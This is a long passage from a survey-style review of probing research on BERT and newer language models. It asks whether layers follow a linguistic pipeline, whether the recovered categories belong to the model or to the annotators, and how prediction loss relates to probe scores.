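A simpler version of the pipeline has three levels. In a 2019 study, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah probed each layer of BERT-base on ten tasks. They concluded that surface information is at the bottom, syntactic in the middle and semantic at the top. Niu and colleagues re-examined these results too. The table gives the layer with the highest accuracy for each task.

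| Level | What the probe has to determine | Best layer of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Length of the sentence | 3 |
| Surface | Which of a set of words it contains | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of its tree | 6 |
| Syntactic | Its top-level constituents | 7 |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 6 |
| Semantic | Number of the object | 7 |
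| Semantic | Tense | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have been swapped | 9 |
| Semantic | Whether a word has been replaced | 12 |

The surface tasks peak first, but the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks all peak between layers 6 and 9. Kendall's τ between a task's best layer and its level (surface, syntactic or semantic) is 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks. Small changes in score can also change which layer is best, because neighbouring layers often score almost the same. For tense, even layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

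Part of the overlap comes from how the tasks were classified. A reviewer questioned whether number and tense are semantic, and Niu and colleagues agreed that they are arguably syntactic or morphological. Moving the three number and tense tasks to the syntactic group would leave two semantic tasks, with best layers of 9 and 12, and no syntactic task would peak later than layer 9. That would look more like a pipeline, but two semantic tasks are too few to establish one.

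Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which also accounts for where in the sentence the information is. Tenney and colleagues' probe used the same layer weights for every sentence, whereas GridLoc weights the tokens within each layer and then the layers themselves, separately for each sentence. The researchers trained GridLoc on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded results for each of 30 passes through the training data, which gave 600 results per task. The 30 results from each run are not independent, because they come from the same probe at different stages of training.

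The result was similar, with a Kendall's τ of 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. The preferred layer also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks. The amount of variation depended on the seed. For swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.

The preferred tokens were far more stable. GridLoc concentrated on the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for subject number, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. In most sentences, it picked the same token at every layer.

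Tree depth was the exception, with GridLoc drawing on prepositions mostly in the lower layers (layer 3.19 on average) and on nouns in the middle ones (layer 7.33). Niu and colleagues point out that this pattern doesn't fit a pipeline, which assigns all parts of speech in one step. But they do not know how the pattern relates to tree depth, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether weights like GridLoc's explain what a network does.

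They also question whether there was a classical pipeline to rediscover. According to their history, the first machine translation researchers separated words, syntax and meaning but tried to pass ambiguities on to later stages instead of resolving them too early. A stricter pipeline became popular only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, under the influence of formal logic and psychological theories that divided the mind into modules. Its supporters soon qualified it, describing processing as "incremental" or "highly flexible". A network that revises its reading of "toronto" would fit these looser accounts quite well.

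### Longer links need more layers

The tasks also differ in how much of the sentence they involve. A name is usually a few adjacent words, while a pronoun and the expression it refers to may be far apart. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) examined whether this difference, rather than the type of linguistic knowledge, could explain the order. They measured context length as the distance between the first and last tokens the probe must label. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the link between "keys" and "here" has a context length of 5, while a one-word name has a context length of 0.

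Slobodkin and colleagues repeated the expected-layer experiment on BERT-base with seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts. They then grouped test examples of similar length and calculated the expected layer for each group.

Within every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But the order reverses if all the dependencies in the test set span nine tokens or more and all the names span three to five. To use invented numbers, suppose the expected layers are 3 for short dependencies, 4 for short names, 5 for long dependencies and 6 for long names. A test set of long dependencies and short names then gives 5 for dependencies and 4 for names, even though dependencies have the lower expected layer at each length.

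That test set is deliberately extreme. In a more realistic comparison, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks in a pair the same mix of lengths. The difference between the two tasks' expected layers became more than 50 times larger in one pair, a change of 1.24 layers, and shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers, in another. In some pairs, the order of the two tasks reversed.

If each task can have any mix of example lengths, 196 different rankings of the seven tasks are possible. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so the data still rule out about 96% of the orders. The figure of 196 is a worst case, because it allows one task to have only short examples while another has only long ones. It doesn't measure how much the ranking varies in ordinary text.

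Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original findings but dispute the explanation. A defender of the pipeline could reply that linking distant expressions is part of coreference, so holding length constant removes some of what makes it a high-level task. But if coreference comes late because it spans more words, then the layers are ordered by distance rather than by how high-level the task is, and a purely syntactic link of the same length should also come late.

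### Do small phrases come before the whole clause?

The same issue arises within a single dependency tree. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the expected layer with Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to find which parts of a tree a probe can recover first. For each layer, the researchers trained a structural probe on a learned weighted average of the vectors up to that layer, then calculated UUAS separately for different parts of the tree.

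In "The concert caused a major stir", some grammatical links connect the verb "caused" to its subject "concert" and its object "stir", and others connect the words inside the phrases "The concert" and "a major stir". A model might build the phrases first and then join them (bottom-up), link the verb to its subject and object first and then fill in the phrases (top-down), or build both levels in parallel.

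The researchers used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, with trees from an automatic parser, and repeated the training with five random seeds. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the skeleton had a higher expected layer than any of the smaller phrases in all four sentence types tested. This suggests a bottom-up order. In GPT-2, the skeleton and the phrases had similar expected layers, which suggests that they develop in parallel. So even this order within syntax may not carry over from masked models to causal ones.

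Distance could also explain the BERT result. Links inside a short phrase mostly join adjacent or nearly adjacent words, while a verb can be several words away from the head of its object. Slobodkin and colleagues' results suggest that longer links should have a higher expected layer, whatever their place in the tree. Comparing phrase links and skeleton links of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

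*Derivational Probing* also relates the timing to the model's behaviour, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base preferred the grammatical verb form in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large in 983. The skeleton tended to emerge earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's failures. The researchers infer that there is a best time to form the skeleton. The evidence for this is thin, because it consists of 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models show opposite patterns.

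### Newer and larger models

Most of this work concerns BERT, but *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An earlier version of the paper reported a pipeline result on eight linguistic tasks. The fifth version omits that result and covers only two properties of individual words, so it does not support citing the paper as evidence of a full pipeline in newer models.

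The two properties are the lemma, which is a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Li and Subramani trained probes on treebanks in six languages. These are the accuracies in per cent for linear probes on some of the English models:

| Model | Lemma: first layer | Lemma: middle | Lemma: last | Inflection: first layer | Inflection: middle | Inflection: last |
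|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 93.9 | 97.2 | 95.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 69.4 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 91.5 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 |

Li and Subramani conclude that lemmas are easiest to read in the early layers of all the models, while inflection remains readable throughout. They take this as a sign that transformers organise linguistic information in similar ways despite differences in size and training. But the decline for lemmas varies widely. Between the first layer and the last, lemma accuracy falls by 35 points in BERT-base but by fewer than 12 in Llama 3.1. The decline is also not steady in the larger causal models. Llama's accuracy, for example, is 79.4 one quarter of the way up and 81.6 three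 quarters of the way up.

The lemma results agree with the finding that surface information is strongest in the lowest layers. The inflection results show no clear stage, probably because endings such as "-ed" reveal most of the answer before the model has processed any context. Neither result is evidence about whether syntax comes before semantics.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports another pattern that BERT and GPT-2 share with newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In the early layers, the tokens it calls "repelling magnets" are overwhelmingly function words, and the correlation between the two categories reaches 0.8. The pattern fades in deeper layers, which the paper likens to the pipeline's order of syntax before semantics. But a layer can distinguish function words by their identity alone, without analyzing the sentence.

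### Which order holds

The evidence best supports a coarse order, in which information about individual words is easiest to read near the bottom of the model and information that depends on the rest of the sentence is easiest to read higher up. In BERT, the expected layer, the best layer for each task and GridLoc's weights all show this order. The lemma results show part of it in newer models.

The evidence for the finer order, from parsing through semantic roles to coreference, depends on the expected layer. On the usual test sets, this measure shows the order clearly in BERT-large, but the centre of gravity does not, and the mix of long and short examples can change the order. The measures can also disagree about a single task. The review by Graichen and colleagues and Hewitt and Manning's results for BERT-large both place syntax in the middle layers. Yet in Tenney and colleagues' experiments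 on BERT-large, the largest gain in labelling dependencies came within the first four layers. Naming the relation between two given words seems to need far fewer layers than finding the whole tree.

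## Are the recovered categories the model's own or the annotators'?

The evidence on layer order still concerns categories that linguists defined in advance, and a supervised probe can return only the labels it is given. If annotators labelled nouns by whether they begin with a vowel, a probe could probably learn those labels too, but we wouldn't conclude that the model itself sorts nouns by their first letter. We therefore need more than a high probe score to conclude that the model uses categories such as "noun" or "subject".

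### Two trees for one sentence

There is also more than one set of textbook categories to find. In 2018, linguists proposed Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which uses the same treebanks as UD but makes auxiliaries and prepositions heads. The running example then looks like this:

```
are  (auxiliary, root)
├── keys  (subject of "are")
│   ├── The  (determiner of "keys")
│   └── to  (preposition, modifier of "keys")
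│       └── cabinet  (object of "to")
│           └── the  (determiner of "cabinet")
└── here  (complement of "are")
```

This tree shares four of its six links with the UD tree, so a probe that recovered one tree perfectly would have a UUAS of 0.67 on the other. If direction counts, the trees agree much less, because only the two determiners have the same head in both. Both trees are valid; SUD is meant to show the differences in surface structure that UD plays down.

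Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, tested which scheme fits the models better. They trained structural probes on both kinds of tree in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language. They combined the distance and depth probes to get directed trees, then scored these by the percentage of words with the correct head.

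UD fitted better on average in both models. Its lead in BERT was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. The results varied widely between languages, as these examples show. Tree height is the number of links from the root to the deepest word, averaged over the treebank.

| Language | Adpositions, share of words | Height in UD | Height in SUD | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
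| Japanese | 25% | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD, by 10 points or more in BERT's best layers |
| Italian | 14% | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD, by 10 points or more in BERT's best layers |
| Chinese | 5% | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD |
| Korean | 2% | 3.86 | 4.07 | neither |
| Turkish | 3% | 3.01 | 3.37 | unclear |
| Finnish | 2% | 3.42 | 4.22 | unclear |
| Basque | 2% | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |

(The paper's results section lists Turkish and Finnish among the languages that lean towards SUD, but its conclusion says that they have no clear preference.)

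Tree height explains most of this pattern. Treating function words as heads adds levels to a tree. The example sentence has a height of 3 in UD and 4 in SUD. Across the 13 languages, the increase in height from UD to SUD correlated at 0.82 with UD's lead. Turkish, Finnish and Basque use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate function words, so the two schemes give their sentences trees of similar height.

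The preference could come from the model or from the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes do badly on links deep in a tree, so they would favour a scheme with flatter trees whatever the model had learned. Another result from Kulmizev and colleagues also suggests that the preference comes from the probe. When they trained a full parser on top of BERT, it found the correct head for 89.9% of words in UD and 89.6% in SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. SUD trees are therefore no harder to parse in general. But the parser was more powerful than the probe, and its training could change BERT's parameters, so its accuracy doesn't show how the original vectors are organised.

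Other theories include distinctions that no dependency tree shows. In *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, Kennedy (2025) applied the structural probe to sentences that have the same dependency tree but different structures under Minimalism, a theory in which sentences are built from nested phrases. Kennedy reports evidence that BERT's vectors capture this deeper hierarchy. The probe could not have learned such a difference directly from dependency trees, although the different sentence types may also differ in their words.

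### A probe that invents its own classes

A more direct test withholds the category names from the probe. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained probes on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phrase is a named entity or whether a dependency links two words. To answer, the probe had to sort each positive case into one of 32 unnamed classes. They call the method latent subclass learning.

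For an input vector *x*, the probe computes a score *W_i x* for each class *i* and combines the scores into one probability:

```
P(yes | x)  =  σ( log Σ_i exp(W_i x) )  =  S / (1 + S),   where S = Σ_i exp(W_i x)
```

Suppose there were only three classes, with scores of 2, 0 and −1 for some phrase. Then *S* = 7.39 + 1 + 0.37 = 8.76, and the probability that the phrase is an entity is 8.76 / 9.76, or 0.90. The phrase goes into the first class, which has the highest score. The training label is only "yes, this is an entity", so the model can use any class that makes that label easier to predict.

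Two further terms in the training objective encourage the probe to use many classes and to place each item firmly in one of them. Adding both terms increased the number of classes that a probe on BERT-large used for dependencies from the equivalent of 3.5 equally common classes to about 15.

The table compares the classes with the annotators' labels. F1 is high when items with the same label share a class and items with different labels do not. The effective number of classes is the number of equally common classes that would be as varied as the actual ones.

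| What the probe sorts | F1, ELMo | F1, BERT-large | Effective classes, ELMo | Effective classes, BERT-large | Effective classes, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| Dependencies | 0.29 | 0.19 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 22.9 |
| Constituents | 0.30 | 0.35 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Semantic roles | 0.24 | 0.24 | 22.4 | 18.7 | 8.7 |

An ordinary probe on BERT-large, trained with all the labels, scored 0.87 on named entities and 0.84 on dependencies. Putting everything into a single class would score 0.23 and 0.11. So without the labels, most of the apparent agreement with UD's relations disappears.

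Some textbook categories did emerge. ELMo's classes matched the label for people with an F1 of 0.81, and BERT's matched the label for dates with 0.70. Neither model had a class for events, laws or languages. Michael and colleagues suggest that these categories require more knowledge of the world. BERT also tended to group people with countries and nationalities.

Other classes differ from the annotators' categories. OntoNotes separates cardinal numbers, such as "three", from ordinals, such as "third", but both models grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with ordinals rather than with larger numbers. The dependency classes gave more weight to position than most linguists would. Modifiers that usually come before a noun, such as determiners and adjectives, formed one broad group, and modifiers that usually follow it, such as relative clauses, formed another.

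The main semantic roles split into much finer classes than the annotators' labels. This may be a fault of the labels, which follow the PropBank scheme. The meaning of a numbered role in PropBank depends partly on the verb, and rival schemes have more specific roles. Such a split lowers F1 even if the finer classes make good sense.

A match found this way is much stronger evidence than an ordinary probe score, because the probe had to form the category without being given it. Failing to find a category is weaker evidence that it is absent, since the method can miss structure that is there. The annotators still have some influence, because they decided which phrases count as entities and which words are linked. Michael and colleagues also chose the strength of the two extra training terms partly by agreement with the annotators' labels.

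### Grammatical relations in multilingual BERT

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, gave the probe trees but no names for the links. They first trained structural probes in 11 languages. Then, for each linked pair of words, they subtracted the dependent's vector from the head's and multiplied the result by the probe's matrix:

```
v  =  B(h_head − h_dependent)
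```

Training pushes the length of *v* towards 1 for every link but does not constrain its direction. If the vectors for subjects and objects point in different directions, the labels cannot be the reason, because the probe never received any.

The languages shared much of the structure. A probe trained on ten languages and tested on the eleventh had an average UUAS of 70.4%, compared with 76.8% for probes trained on the test language and about 55% for the better of two simple baselines. When Chi and colleagues plotted the difference vectors, links with the same UD relation tended to cluster, often with several languages mixed together. Subjects and objects separated, as did subjects without meaning, such as "it" in "It is cold", which UD also gives a separate relation.

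The clusters departed from UD in several ways:

| Relation in UD | What the clusters show |
|---|---|
| One relation for adjectives that modify nouns | Adjectives before the noun and after it form separate groups |
| One relation for determiners | Definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives separate, and so do definite articles that begin a sentence |
| "Not" has the same relation as other adverbs | Negatives form their own group |
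| "Who" in "the man who is hungry" is a subject, while "that" in "I know that she saw me" is a marker | The two kinds of word fall into one group |
| Direct and indirect objects have separate relations | They fall into one group |

The cluster of negatives shows how unstable the standard is. It counts as a departure from UD only because the second version removed the separate relation for negation that the first version had.

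Word identity could produce some of these clusters, since "not" and "the" are single words. But when untrained layers replaced BERT's own, the clusters mostly followed particular words, with one for English "for" and another for French "pour". Words that play the same role in different languages overlapped very little in the untrained layers, so training had brought them together.

However, the evidence is a set of plots, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters agree with UD. They made the plots with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when reducing many dimensions to two, and its results can depend on the settings. Principal component analysis, a simpler projection to two dimensions, showed no clear pattern. The links they plotted still came from annotated trees.

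### Trees without a trained probe

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, removed the probe altogether. They measured how much each word matters to BERT's prediction of each other word. In the running example, one would first hide "are" and record the vector that BERT computes at its position. Then one would also hide "keys" and record the vector at "are" again. If it moves a long way, "keys" matters a great deal for predicting "are". In general,

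```
f(x_i, x_j)  =  distance between  H(x with x_i hidden)_i
                             and  H(x with x_i and x_j hidden)_i
```

where *H(...)_i* is the vector at position *i*. Seven words give 42 such measurements, one for each ordered pair. A standard parsing algorithm then picks the tree whose links have the largest total impact. No part of this procedure learns from a treebank, though the researchers did supply the root of each sentence, for the baselines as well. These are the percentages of words with the correct head in UD:

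| Source of the tree | Short Wall Street Journal sentences | Parallel UD treebank, English |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, perturbed masking | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Each word's head is the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Untrained BERT, perturbed masking | 16.9 | 10.2 |

BERT's trees are far better than those from an untrained network but only 7 to 9 points better than a chain that links each word to the next. Wu and colleagues accept that BERT's dependencies, measured this way, are mostly simple and local. On the parallel treebank, the lead over the chain grew to 12 points when they ignored the direction of the links, which suggests that many errors are about which of two linked words is the head.

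Some of the method's departures from UD seem to match other annotation schemes. In "It closed on Sunday", the method makes "on" the head of "Sunday", as do SUD and an older conversion of the Penn Treebank, while UD makes "Sunday" the head. Kulmizev and colleagues found the opposite preference with structural probes, which favored UD over SUD on average across 13 languages. One phrase is weaker evidence than those averages, but the contrast shows that the measuring technique can influence which grammar a model seems to have.

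Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT "has learned its own syntax" rather than a copy of a human design. They found that the trees helped a sentiment classifier at least as much as a parser's trees did, which suggests that this syntax is useful. But their conclusion goes too far, because a tree that differs from UD could reflect either the model's own grammar or a noisy method. Impact scores also reflect reasons other than grammar why one word helps to predict another. For example, "Hill" is a strong clue to "Capitol" because the two words form a familiar name, whatever their syntactic relation.

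In *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, Buder-Gröndahl (2024) compared perturbed masking with UD in more detail for English. He found several major discrepancies that, unlike the case of "on Sunday", have no counterpart in linguistic theory, and he asks whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT at all. This is a serious objection to treating these trees as the model's grammar. It has less force against the other methods, because a model could represent grammatical relations well and still produce odd trees when the trees are based only on how much one word influences another.

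Researchers can also look for linguistic structure in attention, without training a probe. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which determine how much information each token takes from each other token. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, researchers have found heads that track the objects of verbs, the determiners of nouns and other relations with high accuracy. But they usually find these heads by comparing many heads with annotated relations, so the annotations influence which heads they report.

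### Features from sparse autoencoders

For larger and newer models, the usual tool for finding categories without labels is the sparse autoencoder. It addresses the problem that a single neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as plural nouns and comments in Python code. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each of the model's vectors from a few of them:

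```
x  ≈  b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i
```

Here *d_i* is the direction of feature *i*, *b* is a constant vector, and *f_i(x)* is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and uses no linguistic labels. Researchers then name each feature based on what activates it.

Some features correspond to textbook categories. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions one for German plural endings. It also cites work that found the same feature directions for grammatical concepts in different languages, even in models trained mainly on English. This finding resembles the result for multilingual BERT. The survey cautions that sparse autoencoders do not consistently beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

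Human labels come back in when researchers name an autoencoder's features. There may be many thousands of features, and someone who searches them for "plural" may find a fairly good match by luck. A fairer test chooses the concepts before the search. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) does this with pairs of a syntactic position and a word, such as "actor" as the subject. For each concept, the score is the probability that the matching feature is more active when the concept is present than when it is absent. Unsurprisingly, ordinary sparse autoencoders scored lower than versions whose training tied features to the concepts. The linguists' concepts are therefore not simply the features that an autoencoder finds by default.

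The design of the autoencoder matters too. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports an experiment in which the correct categories were known in advance. The researchers trained small transformers on text from an artificial English-like grammar, and the vectors formed clusters by part of speech. Then they trained several types of autoencoder on the same vectors. Only one type kept the parts of speech fully apart, while in all the others some features were active together across different parts of speech. Some of the categories that researchers find in a large model may likewise come from the tool. (Altering a feature to see whether the model's output changes is a separate test, and belongs with the question of use.)

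### What a match would mean

Philosophers and linguists disagree about what would follow if an unsupervised method found a clean cluster of nouns. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl argues that "models represent linguistic structure" is trivially true on some readings and trivially false on others. It is true even of untrained networks, by the argument from mutual information, if it means only that the vectors contain the information. It is plainly false if it means that the network stores a diagram with nodes marked "noun phrase". An informative claim has to lie between these extremes, and Buder-Gröndahl finds such a claim harder to define than one might expect.

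Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, suggests that a network handles a piece of grammar in a near-discrete way if a small part of the network plays an interpretable causal role in processing that one piece of information. Networks can do this because some of their functions behave almost like switches. A sigmoid, for example, changes gradually for inputs near zero but gives an output close to 0 or 1 for large negative or positive inputs.

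Boleda reviews many examples, including a neuron in layer 9 of RoBERTa that responds to verbs in the simple past and another in layer 2 that responds to the present continuous. Another example is an attention head in BERT that links possessives to their nouns. In "its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", "its" attends sharply to "plant" across five intervening tokens. Some neurons for grammatical properties recur in separately trained copies of the same model, which suggests that the text itself leads models to learn these categories.

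But the definition requires a causal role, so a neuron that only responds to past-tense verbs meets just part of it. Boleda's stronger cases are experiments that change neurons and observe the result. The definition also allows other units to be involved, so it is compatible with a model that spreads most of its grammar over many components.

Boleda also questions whether linguists' categories are sharp enough to serve as a strict standard. The borders between parts of speech are fuzzy, and linguists have no agreed universal set of syntactic relations. Even subject-verb agreement can vary, since "A group of students is crossing the street" and "A group of students are crossing the street" are both possible. On this view, a model that splits determiners or merges two kinds of object may be making a reasonable choice that some linguists would share. But if any departure can count as a reasonable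 alternative, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute. Researchers could make it easier to test by saying beforehand which departures they would accept, for example by listing the analyses that published theories allow.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, and that this knowledge could causally explain what they do. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic output that their makers construct, rather than the structure of natural languages. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because Ruyant asks what the whole model is a model of, as a map is of a city, while Budding asks what inside it could explain its behaviour. A noun cluster is relevant mainly to Budding's question, and only if it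 affects the output.

According to the 2026 survey, models have reusable mechanisms for some grammatical behaviour, but these mechanisms depend on word frequency, differ between models and do not amount to a symbolic grammar.

Nikoulina and colleagues admit that they avoid the dispute by equating linguistic knowledge with probe scores. They trained their structural probe on English UD trees, so in that experiment "linguistic knowledge" means agreement with UD. SUD trees would have given different scores, though perhaps the same ranking of models. Experiments on a model's vectors cannot show whether English speakers themselves group words as UD does.

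## Do models that predict words better hold more linguistic structure?

Researchers test whether good word prediction requires linguistic structure by comparing models that predict well with models that predict badly. They have made bad predictors by removing parts of a network, stopping its training early, or training it on scrambled text. They have also compared models released by different laboratories.

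### The pruning test

A large network may have more parameters than word prediction requires, and probes might be reading grammar from the surplus. Nikoulina and colleagues tested this by pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights permanently to zero. They used a method from Frankle and Carbin's "lottery ticket" hypothesis of 2019, according to which a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task just as well alone. The method has four steps:

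1. Train the network from random starting weights.
2. Set the smallest of the trained weights to zero.
3. Return the surviving weights to their random starting values.
4. Train the network again without the removed weights, and repeat if a smaller network is wanted.

Pruning should keep the weights that matter for prediction and discard the rest. The vectors keep their length, so the same kind of probe fits every version of the model. These invented figures show what each explanation would lead us to expect:

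| Weights removed | Loss | Probe score, if probes read spare capacity | Probe score, if prediction needs the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 80 | 80 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 65 | 80 |
| 60% | 3.1 | 50 | 78 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 45 | 60 |

Probe scores and loss should get worse together if predicting words requires linguistic structure, but the scores should fall before the loss rises if the probes are detecting structure held in capacity the model doesn't need for prediction.

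Nikoulina and colleagues pruned three models. SGNS, a version of word2vec, learns one fixed vector per word by predicting neighbouring words. CoVe is the encoder of a recurrent network trained to translate English into German, so its loss measures how well the network translates. The third was a small, six-layer RoBERTa. They pruned SGNS and CoVe in repeated rounds, but to save time they pruned RoBERTa only once at each of several rates.

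For CoVe and RoBERTa, they used edge probes to test for parts of speech, constituents and named entities, and the structural probe to test for syntax trees. SGNS gives each word a single vector, whatever its context, so they tested whether its vectors matched human ratings of word similarity and could solve analogies.

All three models could lose up to 60% of their weights, and SGNS 80%, without much increase in the loss. Over the whole range of pruning, probe scores mostly fell as the loss rose. Part-of-speech scores fell slowly and constituent scores steeply, which suggests that a small network is enough for part-of-speech tagging, the easier task. Nikoulina and colleagues conclude that their results do not reject the rediscovery hypothesis.

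They also checked whether pruning removed only what RoBERTa had memorised about rare words. Part-of-speech accuracy did fall most for rare words, but a probe can make up for a word's poor vectors if the word is common in the probe's own training data. They therefore separated words rare in RoBERTa's training text from words rare in the probe's. Words common in the probe's data kept nearly the same accuracy until 40% of the weights were gone. Words rare in the probe's data lost accuracy sooner, even if they were common in RoBERTa's. This suggests that pruning damaged the vectors of common and rare words alike, and that the probe made up for the damage when words were common in its training data.

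However, the correlation may have a simpler explanation, because a badly damaged network probably loses information of every kind. A probe for something unrelated to grammar might have shown the same decline, but the experiment did not include one.

### No clear link among the better CoVe models

The relationship also depends on the range of models compared. When Nikoulina and colleagues looked only at the CoVe models with the lowest losses, they found no significant relationship between loss and probe score. The p-values were 0.73 for named entities, 0.31 for parts of speech, 0.18 for constituents and 0.16 for the structural probe.

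They suggest that the best CoVe models contain more linguistic information than the probe needs, and that somewhat worse ones contain just enough. Pruning could then worsen the translation loss before it lowered the probe score. Description length did not reveal a hidden difference either. For constituents, models with losses from 1.9 to 2.5 had nearly the same code length.

This flat range also counts against the spare-capacity explanation, which predicts that probe scores fall before the loss rises. Here the loss rose first. But CoVe is a poor test of either explanation because its vectors are joined to unpruned GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. GloVe alone does well on parts of speech and named entities, so those two scores could not fall much.

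### A good translator with mediocre trees

In an appendix, Nikoulina and colleagues tried to produce a counterexample. They trained CoVe to translate while also disturbing the angles between the vectors of nearby words:

```
loss  =  translation loss  +  α · average of ( w · cos(h_i, h_j) + b − r_ij )²
```

Here *h_i* and *h_j* are the vectors of two words at most five positions apart, *r_ij* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *w* and *b* are the coefficients of a straight line. The second term pushes the similarity of the two words towards a random value, and *α* sets the weight of this term.

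As *α* varied, the structural probe's score fell much more for a given rise in translation loss than it had under pruning. Some models translated almost as well as the best one but had mediocre probe scores. Nikoulina and colleagues accept that a network may therefore be able to reach the same loss with less linguistic information. They add that ordinary training does not produce this kind of solution, which is probably harder to find.

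The paper also gives two reasons for caution about the CoVe result. First, the word vectors at the bottom of CoVe stayed fixed, so the extra term didn't change them. Second, the extra term was applied to the encoder, which reads the English sentence, but the loss came from the decoder, which writes the German one and may have compensated for the damage.

The tree may also have survived in a form that the structural probe cannot extract. The probe recovers trees from the distances between vectors, and the extra term disturbs much the same geometry. Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who, like Nikoulina and colleagues, uses the probe score as the measure of linguistic knowledge.

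### When structure appears during training

Nikoulina and colleagues also probed their RoBERTa at several points during training, as its loss fell and its architecture stayed the same. Scores for parts of speech, constituents and dependency trees peaked after 30 to 60 passes through the training data, while scores for named entities and semantic roles kept improving. The best version of the model came at around 450 passes, so the model went on getting better at prediction without any clear gain in syntactic probe scores.

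The amount of training text seems to matter in a similar way. According to Nikoulina and colleagues, a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues found that models could do most syntactic tasks after training on one hundredth of the text they needed for semantic ones.

Syntax can also appear abruptly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base from three different random seeds and tracked its attention heads. For each grammatical relation, they picked the attention head whose strongest attention most often connected the right two words, then measured how many words' syntactic heads this method found overall. They call this match between attention heads and grammatical relations syntactic attention structure.

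In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, syntactic attention rose sharply and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, began rising rapidly shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. This order suggests, but does not prove, that the attention pattern helps the model choose grammatical sentences.

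Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training itself, by adding a term to the loss:

```
loss  =  masked-word loss  +  λ · Σ γ(x_i, x_j),   summed over all linked words x_i and x_j
```

For two linked words, *γ* is the largest attention weight that any head gives from one to the other, plus the largest in the opposite direction. A positive *λ* penalises attention between linked words, and a negative *λ* rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds:

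| Syntactic attention | Masked-word loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training raised the loss and lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. That conclusion is rather strong, because the penalised model still got 67% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Grammatically linked words also often help predict each other for reasons other than grammar, so the penalty may have blocked more than syntactic information.

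Loss does not always fall when structure increases. The rewarded model was trained to promote syntactic attention, yet it had the highest loss of the four and was no better on BLiMP than the ordinary model. Its BLiMP accuracy began to climb before its syntactic attention had levelled off, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the attention pattern only has to reach some threshold. A brief penalty on syntactic attention slightly improved the loss, perhaps because it gave the model time to learn other useful patterns, but this advantage faded in longer training.

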